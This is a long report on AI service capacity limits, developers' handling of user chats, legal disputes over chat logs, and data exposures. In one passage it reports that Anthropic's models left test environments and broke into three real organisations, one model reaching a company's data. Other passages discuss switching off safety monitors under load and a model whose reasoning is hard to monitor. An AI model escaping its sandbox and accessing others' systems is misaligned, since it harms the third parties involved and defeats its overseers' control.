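| Kimi K3 | No new subscriptions | 19 July | Moonshot promised to reopen "in batches", without a date |
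| GPT-6 Astra | Most paying users had to wait | 3 September | About 5 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | No new $200 subscriptions | 10 September | 30 September, as announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | Smaller allowance on the $200 plan | 30 September | Cancelled by the end of November |

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it called demand "very high, and difficult to predict" and included the model in subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would need usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to put the model back in their plans. But the government suspension took Fable 5 offline within days, and it did not return until after 22 June.

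When the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limit on it until the end of 7 July. Many objected to losing it so soon. Hours before the deadline, Anthropic extended the offer to 12 July (Sharma, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*). It then extended the offer again, to 19 July.

The lasting terms took effect on 20 July. Subscribers to the Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, and holders of premium team seats could still use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly limit. Pro subscribers, who pay $20 a month, got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay for what they used. Fable 5 costs the same per token as Astra, so the credit covers about three long automated jobs at $30 each.

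Even Max subscribers could use Fable 5 less than before. Anthropic had temporarily raised weekly limits in Claude Code, its programming tool, by 50%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* noted that this increase ended as the new terms began. If the normal weekly limit is 100 units, the amount a subscriber could use on Fable 5 fell from 75 of 150 units to 50 of 100.

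Anthropic attributed these stages to limited capacity. *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company widened access as more computing power came online. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) argues that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or more a month for a subscription without the company's best model. Both explanations are plausible, and competition probably had some influence, since the second extension and the lasting terms came soon after OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July.

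Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training new models to serve Fable 5. If it did, the shortage was partly due to how Anthropic chose to divide its chips. The shortage outlasted the launch for people on the cheaper plans. In June, Anthropic said it aimed to make the model a standard part of subscriptions again, but its *Claude Fable models on your plan* still listed Fable 5 as an extra for Pro subscribers in early December, along with Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

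Five days after OpenAI released Sol widely, Altman called the model's growth "insane" and warned of possible "hiccups soon", according to International Business Times' *Sam Altman Says Demand For ChatGPT's New Sol Model is Surging* (2026). He didn't name an outage or say which services might be affected, so this is the weakest evidence of a shortage among the four cases.

Within days of launching Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because 48 hours of demand had pushed it close to the limits of its capacity, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). It gave priority to existing subscribers. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought Moonshot had probably not foreseen how popular K3 would be, and noted that the model needs a great deal of computing power. TechRadar's *I tried to test China’s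 newest ChatGPT rival but couldn’t get in* describes downloading the Kimi app eight days after the halt and finding it too busy to use. K3 is an open-weight model, so in principle other companies can relieve the pressure by running it themselves, but few people own hardware that could hold its 2.8 trillion weights.

OpenAI annoyed its highest-paying individual customers when it launched Astra on 3 September. It gave the model first to organisations in its Daybreak security programme. Subscribers to the $200 plan had to wait, though they were used to getting new models on the first day. Altman apologised for the "messy" rollout (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*). OpenAI offered paying users one reset of their usage limits for each day without Astra. By 5 September it had opened the model to all the main paid plans, according to the Chinese news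 site 凤凰网 (*奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”*, 2026).

Five days later, OpenAI stopped selling new $200 subscriptions. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, said that this plan put the most strain on its systems and that the company wanted "the smallest step" that would keep access broad. This seems sensible in light of the queueing example. The plan allowed 20 times as much usage as Plus, so each unsold subscription could save as much capacity as turning away 20 Plus customers.

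OpenAI said it would reopen the plan on 30 September at the same price but with roughly half the allowance, measured at API prices (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). It had also just released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, at about half the price of their predecessors, so people who used those models could do about as much as before. But Astra's price hadn't changed, so people who had subscribed for Astra would get about half as much of it.

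By the end of November, OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* told subscribers that the cut was "canceled" and that the company had doubled any lower allowance to match the old one. OpenAI had also begun rationing speed by price, adding a $500 plan with a very fast mode that uses up the included allowance for Astra at eight times the standard rate.

### Does launch pressure weaken safety?

A developer that is short of capacity might cut safeguards, because they use the same chips that serve customers and cutting them would free some capacity. Suppose that monitoring added 20% to the work of a public service, as OpenAI estimates it does in its internal research, and that the service was running at 95% of capacity. Switching off the monitor would lower the load to 79%, and the average time in the ten-second queue would fall from 200 seconds to 48.

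That would be very tempting during a severe shortage. But the classifiers on a public service may use much more or much less computing capacity than that, and the calculation doesn't show whether any developer has acted on the temptation. Direct evidence would be, for example, that a company relaxed a classifier under heavy load, cut a safety test short to meet a launch date, or moved safety staff to keep the service running. Public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot about these shortages mostly concerned sign-ups, allowances and prices, so they don't settle the question.

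There is better evidence about how two of the developers handled pressure to launch quickly. Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable 5 sooner. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed Astra for more safety testing, even though rivals already had strong models on sale. Neither decision involved removing protections to launch sooner.

One criticism of Astra comes closer to fitting that story. 鲍 reports in *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车* that OpenAI acknowledged the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of other models, and that safety advocates objected. Their concern was reasonable, since this kind of monitoring had revealed important details of the earlier attack on Hugging Face. By releasing Astra anyway, OpenAI accepted a weakness in one of its safeguards. But the weakness came from the model itself, and there is no clear link between the decision to release Astra and the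 surge in demand.

The timing doesn't show that subscribers' complaints pushed OpenAI into ending an early stage too soon, although they could have. OpenAI had planned to reach all the paid plans within days, and it did so in about two.

A shortage of capacity can make a launch more cautious. Osmonbekov reported that OpenAI first gave Astra to a handful of business customers so that it had time to add capacity. If a developer couldn't have served everyone anyway, it gives up little revenue by admitting people slowly. That reason to go slowly disappears when the new chips arrive, so a developer that wants a pause for safety needs to set one separately.

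### Telling a capacity limit from a safety limit

Ordinary users can best tell a usage limit from a safeguard by checking whether the model still answers questions on other topics. If it stops answering all questions after several hours of use, the user has probably reached their allowance. If it answers questions about cooking and history but not one about a computer virus, a safeguard is the more likely cause.

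Reset times and paid credits also help distinguish capacity limits from safety restrictions. OpenAI shows when an allowance will reset, where it can, and tells subscribers that reaching a usage limit does not mean their account is restricted. Buying credits also lifts some usage limits, but it shouldn't get a request for malware past a safety classifier. OpenAI doesn't sell extra use of every model or feature, though, so a limit that credits can't lift may still be due to capacity.

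When Fable 5's classifiers pass a request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic tells the user. Without that notice, a customer who got a weaker answer could reasonably suspect the company of substituting a smaller model to save chips, because that would look the same from outside as a safety fallback.

It can be hard to tell whether heavy use has exceeded an allowance or broken a misuse rule. OpenAI describes some access on its Pro plans as unlimited but subject to "abuse guardrails", and it prohibits reselling access and automatically extracting data. If an account is restricted after sending thousands of requests a day, its owner may need to ask which limit applied.

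The cause is hardest to tell when a whole model is missing. Many users lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a government order, and in July they faced losing it again, this time from their subscriptions. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, had to explain that Anthropic had imposed the second restriction itself. A model can also be missing because the user's software is out of date or their employer hasn't switched the model on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*, reports that some European buyers faced another obstacle in September because Astra had no EU data zone, an arrangement for keeping customers' data within the EU.

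Developers could clear up much of this confusion by stating the cause of each limit when it takes effect. They have little reason to hide a capacity limit, apart from embarrassment. Explaining a safety limit is riskier, because a message that identifies exactly which safeguard stopped a request also helps attackers get past it. A short notice that separates "too busy" from "not allowed" would reveal much less and still tell most users what they want to know.

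## What happens to users' conversations

Once a service has answered a request, the developer has the text of the conversation and can do five things with it: store it, train later models on it, let staff read it, use it to personalise answers or choose advertisements, and hand it to a court or to whoever buys the business. Most public argument about privacy, and most of the privacy settings that developers offer, concern training. A user who opts out of training may still have their conversations used in the other four ways.

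### One chat on a free account

Suppose a tenant in Chicago uses the free version of ChatGPT and has opted out of having their conversations used for training. The tenant asks which dehumidifier would suit a damp bedroom, then pastes in several emails from the landlord and asks for help writing a complaint.

OpenAI keeps the chat in the tenant's history until the tenant deletes it. OpenAI says it then erases the chat within 30 days, unless it must keep it for security or legal reasons, or has already removed identifying details and separated the chat from the account.

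The setting stops OpenAI from training on the chat, but the tenant could undo this by accident. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, the company may train on the entire conversation. If the tenant gives a thumbs down to a poor dehumidifier recommendation, OpenAI could therefore train on the landlord's emails too.

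Authorised staff and outside contractors may read the chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, help with a support request or a fault, deal with a legal matter, or improve the model. The tenant's setting rules out only the last of these reasons.

OpenAI began testing ads in the US in February 2026, on its Free and Go plans. Users can stop the company from using their past chats and saved memories to choose ads, but it can still use the current chat, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. If a tenant asks about damp, an ad for dehumidifiers could therefore appear below the answer. The manufacturer would learn how many people saw or clicked on the ad, but not what the tenant wrote. OpenAI's rules bar ads near conversations about personal health, so none would appear if the tenant asked about asthma.

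A court can also order OpenAI to preserve the chat or hand it over, whatever the tenant has chosen in the settings.

The tenant could have had better protection by choosing Temporary Chat mode before starting. OpenAI doesn't train on these chats, add them to its memory of the user or show ads in them. It may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### What five developers' terms allow

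In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues reviewed 28 policy documents that six US developers had in place in May 2025. They found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, taking into account a change Anthropic made later that year. They could assess only what the companies disclosed, and this information was often scattered. For example, they had to piece together OpenAI's practices from six documents.

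Developers differ more in how they let users refuse and how long they keep chats. The table draws on the companies' own pages, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the *Terms of Service* of SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok models. The entries for Meta come from King and colleagues.

| Developer | Trains on personal accounts | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats |
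|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | A setting, or Temporary Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the user leaves the training setting on | A setting, or Incognito chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training data if the setting is on |
| Google | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning off Keep Activity, or a temporary chat | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to three years if a reviewer has read them |
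| Meta | Yes | No clear route in May 2025 | As long as Meta considers necessary |
| SpaceXSI | Yes, unless the user opts out | A setting for users who log in, or Private Chat | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |

All of these periods have exceptions. Anthropic, for example, keeps chats for longer if its systems flag them as misuse.

Refusing training has more drawbacks at Google than at OpenAI or Anthropic, because Google uses a single switch, Keep Activity, for both training and chat history. Turning it off stops Google from training on future chats, but those chats no longer appear in the user's history and some connected apps stop working. OpenAI and Anthropic let people refuse training and keep their history. Google's switch also has a gap like the one in ChatGPT, because sending feedback can release up to the last 24 hours of a user's chats.

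Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. It keeps copies of reviewed chats for up to three years, even if users later delete the chats.

SpaceXSI lets authorised staff review chats to improve its products, investigate misuse or meet legal obligations. Anthropic has said it keeps staff out of consumer chats by default, except when a user sends feedback or its safety team needs to investigate. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

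Meta also uses chats for advertising more freely than the other four. Since 16 December 2025 it has used conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts it shows people, and Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was to stop using the assistant. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, Meta says it leaves out some subjects, including health, religion, political views and sexual orientation. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, noted that the new policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user. EPIC, a US privacy group, asked regulators to suspend the practice, objecting that Meta had told users in a brief email and had not asked them to opt in. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users if that changed.

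SpaceXSI's terms give it the broadest rights. Users grant the company an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence to use what they type for any purpose, including displaying it in public forums. Broad licences are common among online services, and this one is not evidence that the company publishes private chats. xAI (2025) told users on a help page that it did not sell their data or share it for marketing, but the company can change that page more easily than users can withdraw the licence. Under the terms, people who use Grok without logging in have less control over whether their data is used for training, because only account holders are given a choice. In 2025 the company said that this did not apply in the EU or UK.

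Business customers usually get by default the privacy protections that consumers have to find and turn on in settings. OpenAI doesn't train on chats from its business plans or API unless the organisation opts in. Google has told customers of Workspace, its office software, that it won't train generative models on their Gemini chats or have people review them. Anthropic automatically deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, with exceptions for misuse, legal duties and services that need longer storage, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. King and colleagues criticise this difference between businesses and consumers as a two-tier system.

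However, a business account that protects the employer's data may not protect the employee's privacy. On ChatGPT Enterprise, the employer's administrators decide how long OpenAI keeps conversations. SpaceXSI warns that an employer may be able to access and monitor an account opened with a work email address. The tenant in Chicago might rather use a consumer chat that OpenAI could train on than a business chat, protected from training, that a manager could read.

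### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer users' chats only if those users had opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and on their programming sessions in Claude Code from those accounts. If users allowed training, Anthropic could keep the data for five years. Anthropic first set the change for 28 September, then moved it to 8 October.

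Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, and they differ because of how Anthropic presented the choice. Existing users saw a notice with a large "Accept" button and, below it in smaller type, a switch for training that Anthropic had already turned on. Users who pressed "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training.

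There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's approach. The company asked users to choose while they were using the product, whereas ChatGPT users have to find the setting themselves. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* called the change "quiet", which seems unfair because Anthropic interrupted its users to tell them about it. Users could also say no and keep the same service, and could change their minds later.

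But people tend to leave defaults alone, and Anthropic chose the default that gave it more data. A neutral version would have shown two buttons of equal size and no preselected answer. Someone who accepted the default by mistake and turned the setting off months later could not fully undo it. Anthropic stops using that person's earlier chats for future training, but it can't remove them from models it has already trained, and it leaves them in training runs that have begun.

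The switch also combined permission to train with permission to store data for much longer, so users could not help improve Claude without letting Anthropic keep the material until 2030. Anthropic lowers the privacy risk by removing identifying details from the data it keeps for training, but storing data for longer still means an accident could expose more of it.

On balance, the notice gave people who read it a real choice, but Anthropic can't assume that everyone who left the switch on had thought about it. It would help to know how many people left it on and how many would have turned it on if Anthropic had asked neutrally.

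### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, so it covers nearly every chat stored under an account. It also protects people who never used the service. If the tenant lived in Berlin, the landlord would have rights over the emails the tenant pasted in.

A developer needs a legal basis for each use it makes of this data. Article 6 of the regulation lists six, of which four matter most here:

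- **Consent.** The person agrees by a clear, affirmative act. Silence or a box that the company has ticked in advance does not count.
- **Contract.** The developer needs the data to provide the service that the person asked for.
- **Legal obligation.** The law of the EU or a member state requires the developer to process the data.
- **Legitimate interests.** The developer has a genuine interest, needs the data to pursue it, and that interest is not outweighed by the person's own interests and rights.

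Under Google's privacy notice, a single chat can involve all four legal bases for processing data. Google relies on contract to answer the user's question and on legitimate interests to improve its models with the conversation. It relies on legal obligations when it responds to a government request, and on consent for certain features, such as remembering details about the user.

The dispute over Anthropic's notice therefore looks different in Europe. A switch already set to on would probably fail the GDPR's test for consent, but a developer that relies on legitimate interests doesn't need consent to train on chats. It has to show that its interest in better models outweighs the intrusion, and let people object. xAI, for instance, directs European users to a setting where they can object to training. In practice this can look the same as the opt-out Americans get, but Europeans can also complain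 to a regulator that the company struck the balance wrongly.

The GDPR also requires a developer to collect data for specific, stated purposes and not to reuse it in ways that conflict with them. Before a company that collected chats to answer questions can use them to choose ads, it has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one or find a separate legal basis. King and colleagues worry that competition for training data gives developers a reason to interpret this rule loosely, and a purpose like "improving our services" is broad enough to cover many uses.

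The regulation sets no maximum number of days for storing data. A developer may keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires, and must tell them the period or how it decides on one. Google therefore has to justify keeping data for 18 months, and Anthropic for five years. King and colleagues quote Meta's policy of keeping information "as long as we need it" for its products, its legal obligations and the protection of its interests. This nearly restates the rule and doesn't tell users whether a chat will be kept for a month or a decade.

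Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, so a developer has an incentive to describe old chats as anonymous. Removing the account name doesn't make a chat anonymous if the text still identifies the person. The tenant's chat includes a landlord's name and probably an address, and would remain personal data until the developer removed those too.

### The New York Times order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, accusing it of training on the newspaper's articles and reproducing them in answers. Other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting chats when users asked. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to keep them. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that the court wanted to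 learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. This concern was sensible, because someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely than other users to delete the chat.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with API customers who had no zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It applied whether or not users had allowed OpenAI to train on their chats. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI did not store their chats. For the users it covered, the order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days.

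OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed. It had a commercial interest in resisting, but the order did reduce privacy for a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The publishers also had a fair point, since courts routinely require companies to stop destroying possible evidence, and only OpenAI had the logs.

The order created a conflict of laws for Europeans. An American court order is not by itself a legal obligation under the GDPR, so OpenAI needed another legal basis for keeping chats that European users had deleted. The company said in June 2025 that it was complying because it had to follow the law, but argued that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

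The two sides agreed to end the general preservation duty from 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers had listed, many of them small news sites. OpenAI said in October that the remaining chats dated from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team could access them.

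The chats that OpenAI had to hand over ended months before the earliest ones it had set aside under the preservation order. The publishers obtained an order for 20 million conversations, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) described as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers. In January 2026 a district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order, finding that Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). The people in the sample were therefore affected more by the ordinary storage of old conversations than by the preservation order.

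In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish the company. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported their claim that OpenAI had deleted logs and hidden for two years that it had tools to search them.

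Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports further allegations from the publishers. They say that OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats before they sued, while telling the court that assembling such records would be burdensome and bad for privacy. They also say that OpenAI removed so much from the 20 million chats that the court found them unusable. These are one side's claims, but if the database claim is true, it weakens OpenAI's privacy argument. It also shows why the exception for de-identified chats in the company's deletion policy matters, since a user who deletes a conversation has no way of knowing whether an anonymised copy survives.

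By early November, the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling that could settle some or all of the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, often in role-play that lasts weeks or months. It stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, this archive became an asset it could sell to pay its creditors.

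State attorneys general raised concerns that month about privacy and the protection of minors. In late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia formally opposed the plan. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the archive held the chats of 2.1 million minors, and that the only bidder Character.AI had named was set up a day before the company picked it. Officials said some of the chats with children were sexually explicit (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*). Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, complained that the company was offering children's "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" without meaningful safeguards (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

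The alleged promise never to sell data matters legally because US law restricts how a bankrupt company can sell personal information that its privacy policy forbids it to transfer. The company can sell the information only in keeping with the policy, or after the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman and approved the sale. The genetic testing company 23andMe was in a stronger position to sell its data when it went bankrupt in 2025. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that 23andMe had told customers in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that a sale of the company could include their data, and that the buyer would have to follow the same statement.

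There is a case for transferring the chats with the service. A character that has lost months of conversation is not much use to the person who was talking to it, and many adult users would presumably rather keep their history than have a court order it destroyed. A buyer could ask each user for permission and delete the chats of those who refused or never replied. But that would make the archive less valuable, and a bankrupt company owes its creditors the best price it can get.

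Constantin gave 1 December as the auction date. Leaving under-18s' accounts and chats out of a sale would address the most serious part of the objection, if Character.AI could identify those users. In 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, as Giella noted, but children may have given a false age when they signed up. An exclusion would also need a rule for the chats of someone who confided in a character at 15 and has since turned 18.

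## When user data has been exposed

Users' data can also reach strangers by accident or theft. Fast growth might make this more likely, because heavy load can trigger faults that lighter use doesn't, and hurried staff can forget to secure a database. Even when growth doesn't cause the mistake, it may increase the number of people affected.

| Incident | What others could see | Known scale | How long | Who found it |
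|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT caching fault, March 2023 | Chat titles, some payment details | Payment details of up to 1.2% of active Plus subscribers | About nine hours | Users who saw strangers' chat titles |
| DeepSeek's open database, January 2025 | Chats and secret keys | Over a million log entries | Unknown, perhaps three weeks | A security firm |
| Shared ChatGPT chats, July 2025 | Whole conversations | Thousands at first count, later nearly 100,000 | Unknown | Journalists |
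| Shared Grok chats, August 2025 | Whole conversations | More than 370,000 | Unknown | Journalists |
| Mixpanel breach, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and rough locations of OpenAI customers | No published figure | A single theft | Mixpanel |
| Intrusion at OpenAI, July 2026 | Employees' ChatGPT accounts | Several employees | Unknown | Outside researchers |
| Intrusion at Anthropic, October 2026 | Business contacts, account records, internal messages | No published figure | Anthropic cut off access the same day | The intruders and Anthropic's monitoring |

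### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

Load comes closest to being a direct cause in the oldest of these cases. ChatGPT kept copies of users' information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that it did not have to consult its main database for every request. OpenAI explained afterwards how the cache gave some people other users' data:

1. ChatGPT's server sent requests to the cache over a shared pool of connections and used each connection for one user after another.
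2. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection.
3. The next request on that connection could then pick up the old reply, even if it came from a different user.
4. Usually the old reply was the wrong type of data, and the user saw an error. Sometimes it was the right type, and the server treated it as genuine.

The flaw was in an open-source program that OpenAI used to connect to the cache. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI changed its server and accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, some users could see the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new chat. Some Plus subscribers' names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits of their card numbers were also visible.

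OpenAI took ChatGPT offline that day, patched the flaw, contacted the subscribers whose payment details it might have exposed, and published an explanation later that week. The company believed that very few people's payment details had been seen by anyone else, because a stranger would have had to open a misdirected email or visit a particular account page during those hours.

A rough formula separates the effects of growth and load:

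wrong replies = requests × share cancelled × chance that an old reply looks valid

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service makes 100 million requests to its cache in a morning, cancels one in a thousand, and one in a thousand of the leftover replies looks valid. It will show 100 people somebody else's data. Twice as many requests would raise that to 200, or to 600 if the extra traffic also slowed the service enough to triple the cancellation rate. The number of people affected therefore grows in proportion to traffic, and can grow much faster when the service is overloaded.

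OpenAI traced the cancellations to its own change, not to a rush of users. It added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. That check would have stopped the leak at any level of traffic, and its absence explains the incident better than load does. OpenAI also strengthened the cache against connection errors "at extreme load", so its engineers evidently thought load could make such errors more likely.

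### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text and secret keys that programs use to identify themselves. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured it. Wiz didn't count the people affected. DeepSeek appears not to have published its own account, so it is unclear whether anyone else accessed the database before Wiz did.

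DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January and within days had one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, two weeks before the release, so DeepSeek was already recording chats in this form before most of its new users arrived. The entries don't show when the database became reachable from outside, and someone may have opened it by mistake during the surge in users.

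Wiz examined DeepSeek's security because so many people had started using its models, and it found the exposed database within minutes, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. DeepSeek's popularity better explains why the exposure was discovered than why it happened. An obscure company could make the same mistake and leave it uncorrected for much longer.

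A misconfigured system also led to a data exposure involving Anthropic in 2026, though the data did not belong to Anthropic's users. In July, the company disclosed that its models had left test environments and broken into three real organisations. The Record reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra for OpenAI, and that this misunderstanding had left the test machines connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of a real company's data, according to GovTech. The victims hadn't noticed the break-ins, which Anthropic found by reviewing its own records after OpenAI reported a similar incident. When Anthropic went public, it had still not contacted one of the three organisations.

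### Conversations that users shared

ChatGPT and Grok both let users share a conversation through a link. In the summer of 2025, many of these shared conversations appeared in search engine results.

ChatGPT users had to tick a box to make a shared chat "discoverable", and smaller text below explained that the chat could then appear in web searches. Fast Company reported at the end of July that Google listed nearly 4,500 such chats, some about people's health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option within about a day, called it a short-lived experiment and began asking search engines to take the pages down. These steps could not remove copies that others had already made, and 404 Media reported days later that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 of the chats.

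Grok users got less warning. Forbes reported in August that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Pressing the share button published the chat on a page that search engines could find, with no notice to the user.

The share features in ChatGPT and Grok worked as their developers had built them, and neither service was overloaded. ChatGPT's users had ticked a box to agree, although someone sending a recipe to a friend may not have read the small print under it. Grok's users had no comparable choice. Having more users increased the number of exposed chats, but the same button would have misled the users of a small service just as badly.

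### Suppliers' breaches

OpenAI used an outside company, Mixpanel, to study how people used the website for its API. In November 2025 an attacker used a fraudulent text message to break into Mixpanel and steal some of its data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). The stolen data could include customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. OpenAI said in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) that the data contained no chats, passwords or payment details.

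Mixpanel noticed the attack on 8 or 9 November and told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach and began notifying customers the next day. For more than two weeks, customers had not known that a stranger could use details of their accounts to send them convincing messages. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. Its announcement had mentioned only API users, and in December OpenAI corrected it to add some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website.

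OpenAI correctly stressed that nobody had breached its own systems, but customers had given their details to OpenAI, which chose to pass them to Mixpanel. A promise to delete chats quickly would not have protected these customers, because the attacker took account records.

A supplier's weak security can expose a model as well as people's data, as happened in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos models, which were being released in stages. Another supplier, Mercor, recruits people to give feedback on AI systems. Tom's Hardware reported that intruders got into Mercor through an open-source tool and exposed personal information, and that several groups of people are suing the company over it. Another group then used what it learned from the stolen material to find Mythos and use it without permission.

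### Intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, which gave them access to OpenAI's software. They started from a flaw in another company's software, which OpenAI used for its community forum (Сизов, *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI*, 2026). The researchers said the work took less than 72 hours (CBS News, *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*, 2026). They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, and received $6,500. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems. The incident became public in September.

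The October intrusion at Anthropic also began with other companies' software. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, said its AI agents had found ways into sensitive systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and staff messages.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but gave a milder account of it. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that, according to the company, Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to breach Anthropic's own software. The agents then reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic said these systems held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records, but no conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

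Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that Anthropic told federal officials, disabled the software until the supplier had confirmed a repair, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible.

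Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he thought many companies had the same difficulty. The important point for users is that the agents did not reach the conversations, which Cathedral doesn't seem to dispute.

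### Italy's orders and fine

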